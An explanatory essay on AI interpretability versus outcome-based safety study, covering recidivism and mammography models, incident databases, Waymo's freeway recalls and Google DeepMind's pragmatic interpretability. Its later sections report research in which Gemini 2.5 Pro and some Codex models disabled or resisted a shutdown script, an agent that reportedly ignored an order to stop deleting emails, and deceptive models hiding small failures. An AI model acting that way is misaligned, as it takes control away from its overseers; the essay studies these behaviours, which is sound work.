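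The case for models that are understandable by design is strongest where outcomes are noisy. Whether a released prisoner reoffends depends on many things that no record contains, so every model's accuracy soon reaches a limit, and a simple model may reach the same limit. The case is weaker where more complex models keep finding useful patterns, as they often do in images and text. There, none of the nearly-best models may be simple enough for a person to understand.

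A recent test with prison records supports Rudin on noisy problems. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a risk score that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and tested several models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on people who reoffended and on people who didn't. A simple score sheet reached 70.0%. A much more complex model, of a kind an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi, reached 70.7%.

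RisCanvi is a logistic regression on 43 facts, one of the plainer kinds of model, but it predicted poorly, scoring 55.3% and missing 84% of the people who reoffended. Singh and Castillo also note that prisoners and staff typically can't see the rule behind such a score.

Having many good models to choose from also creates a problem for Rudin. Singh and Castillo built 78 score sheets that were about equally accurate. Two sheets picked at random gave a person the same prediction 91% of the time, but for about 30% of people at least one sheet disagreed with the rest. A prisoner in that group could follow every step of her score and still ask why the prison service hadn't chosen a sheet that rated her a low risk. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the sheets produces. This reduced false alarms among people who didn't reoffend from 43% with their single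 score sheet to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

### When the readable model is less accurate

Rudin thinks glass-box models can work for images too. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she describes models for reading mammograms that compare part of a new image with parts of earlier images. She says this approach hasn't lost accuracy on the usual computer vision benchmarks.

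A later project she took part in did find that a simpler model predicted less well. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built a simpler version of Mirai, an opaque system that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. AsymMirai looks for differences between the left and right breast. The team tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients, using the same ranking measure as in the prisoner tests. AsymMirai scored 0.79 to Mirai's 0.84 for cancer within one year, and 0.66 to 0.71 for cancer within five. The team calls this similar performance, but both differences were statistically significant, and a patient who ranks too low may miss an early diagnosis. AsymMirai also isn't fully readable, because it keeps Mirai's deep-learning "front end" and replaces only the rest, according to ecancer's *Researchers develop deep learning model to predict breast cancer*.

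If the opaque model is more accurate, a hospital has to decide whether its opacity matters. In 2019, the ethicist Alex John London gave the main argument for using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that where people know little about causes, they should rely on careful tests of what works, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk.

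London wants regulators to limit each system to particular tasks, after tests in varied settings and trials that compare it with ordinary care. The comparison with drugs holds only for models that have passed such trials, and a good score on past records is much weaker evidence. Rudin mentions a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine and not anything about the patient's body. Such a network might do well until a hospital bought new equipment.

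London himself discusses the hardest case for his view. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted what its data could show, which was who dies given the usual care. The mistake would be to use those predictions to decide who needs care most.

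That seems right, but somebody has to notice the mistake before a hospital starts sending patients with asthma home. More tests on the same records wouldn't reveal it, because the asthma patients in those records did well. A trial might, but at some risk to the people in it, while a readable model could reveal it before any patient was at risk. London's warning about readable models is still fair, because people who see that a model links two things may wrongly assume that one causes the other.

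Rudin's proposals are milder than her title implies. She suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. London's main argument doesn't count against this rule, since patients would lose no accuracy. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She prefers rules like these to a legal right to an explanation, which may not require the explanation to be accurate. She and London disagree over cases like Mirai, where the black box is somewhat better. London's argument supports using it once trials confirm the advantage, while Rudin would want people to try harder to find a readable model. How often they disagree in practice depends on how common such gaps are.

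Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, writing about health care in 2021, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations, but their remedy is closer to London's. They argued that the methods then available couldn't reliably support decisions about individual patients. They recommended validating models thoroughly and warned against requiring explainability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. If a doctor makes the final decision, much depends on whether the doctor can tell when the system is wrong.

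### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on how the presentation of a model affects people's behaviour. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. For some, the model had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it had eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone got the same predictions for all but one apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

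The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs, even though the model priced ordinary apartments more accurately than they did. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. People who could see the weights corrected that price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had similar results.

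In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and this time seeing the weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistakes. In the fourth, the researchers warned about half of 800 people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people do worse if they hadn't been warned, but made no significant difference if they had. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment.

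The participants were members of the public, paid between $1.00 and $2.50 for a short task, and the experiments tested only one kind of model. A doctor who uses the same score every day might do better, or might stop paying attention to it. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that a readable model makes its users vigilant. Two simple measures, warning people about unusual cases and asking for their own estimate first, seemed to remove the harm, but neither made seeing the weights an advantage.

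The researchers themselves did benefit from seeing the weights. They saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and used this to design the apartments that would fool it. Rudin described a similar case to Quanta Magazine, involving a model that predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Staff at the power company saw that it relied on the number of neutral cables and said this couldn't be right, which led the team to a flaw in the database. The evidence for glass-box models is therefore stronger for experts looking for faults than for users working through a list of cases.

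Even a short model can take some care to read. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons people read off decision trees and rule lists may be correct but include many irrelevant conditions. For example, the third rule in the Florida list is the first that applies to a man of 30 with six prior offences, so a literal account of his result would mention his age to explain why the earlier rules didn't apply. But anyone with more than three priors gets the same prediction at any age. Such irrelevant conditions are easy to spot in a list of three rules but harder in a list of thirty, so *No silver bullet* recommends having a program compute the shorter reason.

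### Language models

Rudin once thought that low-stakes uses of AI didn't need interpretable models. She told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT changed her mind, because language models that people can't interpret are harder to control and so more likely to help spread dangerous misinformation. Her best evidence, however, comes from tables whose columns had known meanings before training, whereas a language model has to learn which features of a text matter. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the broader point that many real problems are too complex for the simplest kinds of model.

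Rudin's proposed rule still applies to language models, because people choose what to use them for. A bank with an equally accurate score sheet would have to use it instead of a language model, so it wouldn't need to find out whether the model's stated reasons for refusing a loan were its real ones. But nobody can write a score sheet for answering legal questions or fixing software.

Guide Labs, an AI company, is trying to build language models that are interpretable from the start. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, says in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that reverse-engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. He has a stake in the alternative because his company is pursuing it.

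In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a model that must pass its internal representation through a "concept module" before it can predict a word. The module breaks the representation down into concepts that people can understand. In February 2026 Guide Labs released a model with eight billion weights, a quarter as many as the Qwen3 model whose neurons Cammarata audited. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it writes to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts and to its training data. Users can also turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

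It is hard to judge how much this design reduces performance. Ismail and colleagues say that they reached this size without sacrificing any. According to the February announcement, Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That suggests efficient training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. Isolating it would require comparing two models of the same size, trained on the same text, with and without the module. In June, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reported that both capability and interpretability improved as the company increased the computing power used for training about a thousandfold. But both could improve while the models' performance stayed just as far behind that of opaque models, or fell further behind.

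In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, the author worries that the model could look interpretable even if its labelled concepts had no real effect on its decisions. As the author understands the design, an ordinary network computes its final internal state and then passes it through a sparse autoencoder trained to match those concepts.

If every prediction passes through the module, its features must have some effect. But a feature labelled "medical advice" could also carry information about something else, and the layers before the module could be as hard to read as those of any other language model. Researchers can check the label by turning the feature down and seeing whether only the medical advice changes. They already run that kind of experiment on opaque models, and Guide Labs' labels would need to pass it too.

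## The case for studying failures in use first

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many AI products already in use don't work, which is a more basic problem than the one Amodei and Rudin worry about, that people can't see inside a model. Michigan's automated system for catching unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An official could have found the mistake by checking his claim, without knowing how the system reached its answer.

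People who want to study failures first argue from cases like this that much of the harm comes from the data, users and incentives around a model, so a complete account of its internals would leave that harm in place. They have a precedent in aviation, which became very safe while people investigated one accident after another. They can also start measuring outcomes now, whereas Amodei expected reliable interpretability to take until 2030 at the earliest.

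### Bad photographs and discarded records

Raji and colleagues started with a list of more than 800 AI controversies compiled by journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology failed and did harm, and sorted the failures into four groups. Some systems had an impossible task, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, failed when people used them in new conditions, or did less than the seller promised.

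Some deployed systems have failed for reasons that no study of a network would reveal. In one year, police in Las Vegas used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely. Amazon promoted its facial recognition service with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%. When the American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting to compare photos of members of Congress with mugshots, the service wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should use 95% or 99%, but it had put that advice deep in its manuals, and at least one police client said it didn't know about the recommendation.

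Idaho fits this argument less neatly. The state used a formula to limit assistance for people with disabilities, and some of them suddenly lost much of their allowance. A court had to order the state to disclose the formula before outsiders learned that its builders had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Looking inside the formula did help, though the obstacle was secrecy rather than complexity.

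The 283 cases illustrate many ways a system can fail, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all harm comes from the setting, because Raji and colleagues chose cases in which the technology failed and set aside failures of the surrounding infrastructure. Their point about explanations is more general. Telling a refused loan applicant how to improve her chances helps her only if the model can distinguish good risks from bad ones. Otherwise, even an accurate explanation only shows her how to get approved by a model that can't judge risk.

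The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the 2026 safety report, reprinted their table of failures. It added that some faults appear only in realistic use, or look different there, so even informative tests before release may not be enough.

### From a report to a repair

Studying an incident usually takes six steps. Someone reports an event, and someone checks that it happened. Investigators classify it and look for contributing causes. The operator then changes the system and watches for a recurrence. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, went through all six steps in 2026. It had started offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Fox News, and the following spring its cars began driving into roadworks.

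Waymo described the events in a report to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five times. A Waymo safety committee started reviewing the events the next day.

Verification was fairly easy for Waymo, which owns all the cars. It is harder for the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue introduced in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020). The database's editors rely on published accounts, and most of their recent incident titles contain the word "reportedly" or "allegedly".

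Classifying failures means deciding which events count as the same failure. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo treated all 13 events as one defect, although ignoring a sign on a ramp and driving between cones look like different mistakes. The database also covers the Arizona and California events in a single entry. It calls a repeat a "variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* describes as an event with causes, harms and a system similar to those of an incident already on file.

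Investigators normally expect to find several contributing causes. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a flight control computer failed in icing conditions and poor visibility, causing the displays to fail too. The same fault would have been less dangerous on a clear day. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) mentions fault-tree analysis as one way to look for such combinations in AI incidents. The analyst starts with the harm, asks which conditions, alone or together, could have produced it, and then asks the same about each condition.

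Waymo's filing gives two possible causes: the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of roadworks, or it failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. This diagnosis covers the driving system's behaviour but not what any part of a network computed.

It was enough to suggest a repair. From 16 June Waymo installed software that recognised roadworks better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in them. The company also made changes outside the network, such as improving its information about planned closures and making it easier for remote staff to assist a car that had driven into one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. Air traffic organisations often wait longer before using a change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes changes that must run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

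The next step was to check whether the failure recurred after the repair, and it did. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on US 101 on 5 November. California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told the broadcaster KQED that the new incidents had come after corrective action for those in May (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

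Advocates of incident study can fairly say the method worked, since it exposed a bad repair before anyone got hurt. Advocates of interpretability can reply that people who understood why the cars entered the closures might have fixed the problem the first time. The public record doesn't settle this, because the autumn failures may have had a different cause from those in the spring.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

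McGregor modelled the database on aviation, where an accident causes substantial damage or loss of life and an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, and an accident if it burns them first. In AI, "incident" usually covers both. Near misses are worth studying because they are more common than crashes and the people involved can usually describe what happened.

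People report near misses only if it is safe to do so. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates pilots, air traffic controllers and crew, but NASA collects their voluntary, confidential reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from this that reporting should be separate from liability, and that investigators should be separate from both airlines and regulators. Otherwise, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

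McGregor says that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of this constant self-examination. Aircraft and training also improved over that period, and regulators approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers. Because engineers designed the aircraft, an investigator who finds a cracked turbine blade can ask them what the blade does and how much stress it can take, but an investigator of a language model has nobody to ask. Aviation is therefore good evidence for investigating failures, but weaker evidence that investigation can come before understanding the machine.

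The comparison with aviation has other weaknesses too. McGregor himself points out that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI for almost anything. Pilots know when they have had a near miss, and they have a strong reason to prevent the next one because they are on board. The woman who was refused a loan by the bank may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. A finding about one type of aircraft can stay useful for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. Fraudsters also adapt to new safety procedures, unlike physical hazards such as ice on a wing.

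### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database started with more than 1,000 reports, but several reports can concern one incident, and 18 of the early ones were about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. On 13 January 2025 the database held 874 incidents, all of which were downloaded for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the editors added 148 more between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. They had added 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three before that. The database's *Large language model developers* page now includes Incident 1783.

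A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists about 17,991 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many. A hazard is an event that could lead to harm. The monitor draws on news articles, and some entries include an AI-generated explanation of why the event qualifies. The two catalogues can differ this much because they use different definitions and ways of reporting, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes of AI incident databases generally.

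Both catalogues cover more than malfunctions. Of the 148 new entries, Atherton groups 27 as scams and impersonation, 25 as political influence and 12 as synthetic sexual abuse. In most of these, somebody used a working tool to hurt someone else. Eleven of the 148 concern AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves), cybersecurity or operational misuse. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classified an earlier set of incidents from the same database, tagged 51% as intentional. This supports the premise that much harm comes from people rather than from a hidden mechanism, although an interpretability researcher could answer that their work was never meant to solve deepfake fraud.

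The figures also leave out many failures. Companies have little incentive to disclose their failures, and many victims don't know that AI was involved. The main public databases depend mostly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains, so they usually miss failures that no journalist hears about. The entries also depend on what the editors look for. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton saw reports of fake videos around an election there and worked back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

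Even a complete list would lack a denominator. The rate at which a system fails is

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{number of failures}}{\text{number of uses}}$$

and the databases supply only an incomplete version of the top line. Writing in TIME, Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If the use of AI doubled each year over the same period, the average use became safer. The OECD divides by the number of news stories about AI and finds that the share concerning incidents has fallen, but that mostly tells us what journalists write about.

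Waymo's roadworks incidents raise the same difficulty. Its cars had 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Without knowing how many closures the cars met on freeways in each period, nobody can tell whether the summer's repair helped a little or not at all. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company said in May that its cars met construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets.

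The databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than how often. In one of McGregor's examples, an automated system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after its camera detected her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. After reading about that single case, an engineer building a driverless car can add pictures of people on buses to the safety tests without knowing how common such errors are. Similarly, someone planning a translation feature can read about the man who was arrested after his "good morning" was translated as "attack them", and can label the text as a machine translation.

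### 271 million miles

Driverless cars are one of the few uses of AI with a good denominator. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
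| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the full distance, Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020, so the reduction is about 82%. This is the best evidence that people can establish safety from outcomes. Researchers can count injuries without knowing what the network computes, just as doctors can test a drug without knowing how it works.

The data come from Waymo, the company with the most to gain, but outsiders can check much of the data. Waymo must report its crashes to the regulator, it publishes the data behind the comparison, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It first had to decide which crashes to count, because self-driving companies report even tiny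 bumps. It judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles were serious enough that a human driver would probably have reported them to the police.

Waymo makes the opposite adjustment to its injury figure. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the company raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be large, at about 74%. The result also varies by city, from 90% in San Francisco to 65% in Los Angeles. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired ones, so the figures don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver.

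A crash rate can be good even when the causes of the crashes are unknown, and investigators may find those causes in unexpected places. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a front wheel fell off.

But the human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure can't show how Waymo compares with people there. The roadworks failure also wouldn't have affected Waymo's injury rate, because it caused no collisions. The company found the failure by reviewing events that had not yet caused harm, and only after its cars were carrying passengers on public freeways. Waymo's good record in one setting didn't guarantee that its cars would do as well on freeways, and its crash statistics didn't reveal the roadworks problem.

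In few other uses of AI can researchers measure failures even this well. With driving, it is easy to recognise a crash and count the miles. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, someone would have to decide what counts as harm, find out what the user did next, and compare it with what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

### How companies study live use

The companies that run language models know how much their models are used, which outsiders would need to know to calculate failure rates. They also have fuller records than the public databases, which contain only what someone has published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. But those records consist of people's private conversations and code.

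Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis. In Clio, the company's tool for this kind of work, a language model reads each conversation and writes a summary that leaves out identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and shows staff a description of each remaining group. To find out how often an agent deletes files without permission, investigators could have the model check every session and report only the total.

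Such studies can give a different picture from laboratory tests. In an earlier study, quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic compared data from Claude Code with results from METR, which measures what AI agents can do. METR had found that a Claude model could handle tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but only about one turn in a thousand in Claude Code lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, since METR measures how long a person would need and Anthropic measured how long the model ran. The model also stops to ask questions in real use, and people interrupt it. Those interruptions may prevent failures that would occur in a test, or hide a weakness that will matter once people stop paying attention.

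Protecting privacy makes safety research harder. Discarding small groups of conversations protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it also discards new and rare failures, which start as small groups. The summaries can include only what the summarising model detects, and it might miss a subtle deception as easily as the user did. Outsiders also have to trust the company to ask awkward questions and publish the answers, which is one reason some lawmakers now require companies to report serious incidents.

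### The accident that comes too late to study

All of this assumes that people can learn from a failure and carry on. If an AI system helped someone release an engineered disease, or escaped human control, people might not get a chance to prevent another serious accident.

In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears about losing control of AI "extremely premature", arguing that a system must work before it can become too capable to control. This argument was reasonable for a faulty fraud detector, but it is a poor response to concerns about the AI agents of 2026, some of which can break into computer systems without help.

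A better reply is that smaller failures usually come before disastrous ones. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 24 times in 2026 without hitting anyone. Atherton lists an incident in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, even though she told it to stop. Only her emails were at risk, but ignoring an order to stop could be disastrous in an agent that controls something important. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, clumsy attempts at serious misbehaviour should also appear before competent ones.

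The reply works only if the small failure has the same cause as the large one, people notice it, and they repair it in time. The third condition often fails even when the other two hold. Waymo's first freeway repair didn't last. The company had also recalled its cars in December 2025 for driving past stopped school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now investigating because most of the violations came after the repair. Even in aviation, despite its experience, a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

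The second condition is the one that worries Amodei and Hubinger, since a deceptive model would have a reason to avoid small failures. Earlier, less capable models might still get caught trying to deceive, which would be a warning. But developers might then train away only the misbehaviour they can see.

A long record without a disaster also doesn't show that disasters would be few if a system were used more widely. If a kind of accident has never happened in $N$ miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below roughly $3/N$ per mile. For Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that limit is about 1.1 per hundred million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if cars like Waymo's did all that driving, a kind of accident that has never happened so far could happen as many as 35,000 times a year.

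People can reduce the danger by limiting what a system may do until it has a longer record, and by withdrawing it when small failures appear. Waymo took every car off the freeway within days. A developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw the model, because other people already have copies.

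## The case for judging interpretability by its use on real problems

People who investigate a failure can try whatever might help, whether or not it involves looking inside the model. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argues for this approach in *EIS II* with a parable about the Google service that labelled Black people as gorillas. Alice, a gifted interpretability researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process the faces of people and gorillas, and she publishes an account of them supported by five kinds of evidence. When someone edits the model as her account suggests, it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices the lack of Black people in the training data and suggests retraining on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem.

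Casper made up both endings, so the parable can't show that Bob's approach usually works better. A reader commented on the essay that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the service from labelling anything as a gorilla. The parable does illustrate Casper's view that an engineer should treat a circuit diagram, a test score and a known gap in the training data as the same type of thing, because each matters only if it helps someone do something with the model. He objects to judging them by different standards, so that Bob has to fix the service while Alice only has to explain it. He accepts that models which secretly wait to betray people are probably a big concern. But he says that many other harms have nothing to do with deception, and that mechanistic interpretability isn't uniquely useful even against deception.

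Another reader replied that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars at everything, yet the people who judged them leniently turned out to be right. That is a good reason to fund a young technology, but a developer about to release a model because an interpretability tool found nothing wrong needs to know how well the tool works today.

### A team gives up its main aim

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that fully reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer their main aim. They wanted to work directly on problems that people must solve for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI here means AI that can do most things about as well as people. They call this approach pragmatic interpretability and name Casper among its earlier advocates.

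The team was disappointed with what it and others had achieved using the older approach. Sparse autoencoders still left out a good deal when reconstructing a model's activations, and the team saw no sign that this would change. When researchers disable one part of a network to learn what it does, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment unreliable. The way people use models had also made them harder to interpret, because an agent that picks its words partly at random, runs other programs and writes pages of reasoning does far more than a single pass through a network. The team also didn't expect models that are interpretable from the start to become cheap enough for the most advanced systems. Guide Labs released one such model, Steerling-8B, two months later, but it is too small to show whether they will.

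But partial understanding had proved useful. The team pictures a network as readable structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the tail, which the team is willing to ignore or put limits on. This concedes a lot to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because a team that ignores the tail can't promise that a model has no rare faults.

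### What counts as progress

A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it mostly scored on how closely they reproduced a model's activations and how few active features they needed to do so. The scores improved, but nobody could say whether a version with, for example, a tenth less error was any better at showing that a model is lying. The researchers say they learned far more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, where the autoencoders often did worse than the team had predicted.

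Nanda's team now wants every project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones. Researchers should judge a proxy task by asking whether success would make them believe they had come closer to the larger goal, which the team calls the North Star. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, also ties the tasks to concrete safety goals. Catching today's misuse can be a goal in itself for someone doing applied work, but for Nanda's team it would mainly be a way to find out which methods work.

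A proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and miss any carefully planned lie. The team tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own tests and to replace a test once it stops tracking the goal.

Researchers outside the companies make similar demands. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, complains that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action. Barez proposes a system that experts in other fields could question and correct without knowing how AI works. For example, a loan officer could ask why the model had refused an applicant, get an answer in terms of credit and tell the system what to change. The paper is a research agenda, and its eight questions are still open.

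### A model that disabled its off switch

One of the Google DeepMind team's own investigations followed these steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer's command line, where it had to request each new problem. Its instructions included a warning that the computer would shut down after one of these requests, before the model had finished the set. The model could find the script that controlled the shutdown, and sometimes disabled it. Models sometimes did so even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown.

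The researchers' ultimate goal was to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is, or has a harmless explanation. As a proxy task, they looked for a small change to the instructions that would stop the behaviour, since a correct explanation ought to let them predict one. White-box methods are resource-intensive on a model as large as Gemini, so they began by reading its chain of thought. This suggested that Gemini was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and that it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers added a statement that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time, and they stopped without looking inside the model.

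This is good evidence that unclear priorities caused Gemini's behaviour, but the explanation may not carry over to other models. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. OpenAI keeps those models' weights private, so Nanda's team couldn't investigate them and could only guess that models trained on programming tend to treat a shutdown script as a puzzle.

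The team recommends starting with prompts, written reasoning, probes and steering because researchers can try them quickly and so learn more per hour. Complicated methods have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and engineers running a real product may refuse to use them. The team used to think that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous, but no longer does. Both white-box and black-box methods can mislead, and the team thinks rigour comes from trying to prove an explanation wrong and from combining several kinds of evidence.

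Sometimes a problem does call for work on the internals. In a project that the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, when every example contains a misleading cue. A capable model might, for instance, notice hints that it is in training. The proxy task was to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data at all. They first tried to block the changes to the weights that pushed the model towards the unwanted concept, and this failed. Then they removed the concept from the model's activations during training. For a concept with a single direction $u$ of length 1, that means replacing the activations $h$ with

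$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

so that nothing along $u$ is left for training to build on. The method helped to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely.

### Curiosity with a deadline

A project can also begin with curiosity. Google DeepMind advises researchers to choose a setting that shares something important with future systems, such as a model that reasons at length or a real case of deception. They should set a time limit in advance (DeepMind's own team aims for two weeks) and stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, they should look for a task that their insight helps with. If they can't find one, they should move on, or extend the deadline once at most.

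Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked in roughly this way when they studied what a model gains from training in reasoning. They compared a reasoning model with a base model, one without that training, and measured how far apart the two models' predictions were at each word:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to $w$ as the next word, and $D$ is zero when they agree completely. $D$ was large in only a few places, mainly at the start of sentences in which the reasoning model reconsidered, such as those beginning with "Wait". If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model reconsidered fairly well. So perhaps the base model could already reconsider its work, and the training had taught it when to do so. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only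 to signal when to reconsider. The pair recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers hadn't planned this test when they began, and the team is happy for a proxy task to be found late in a project.

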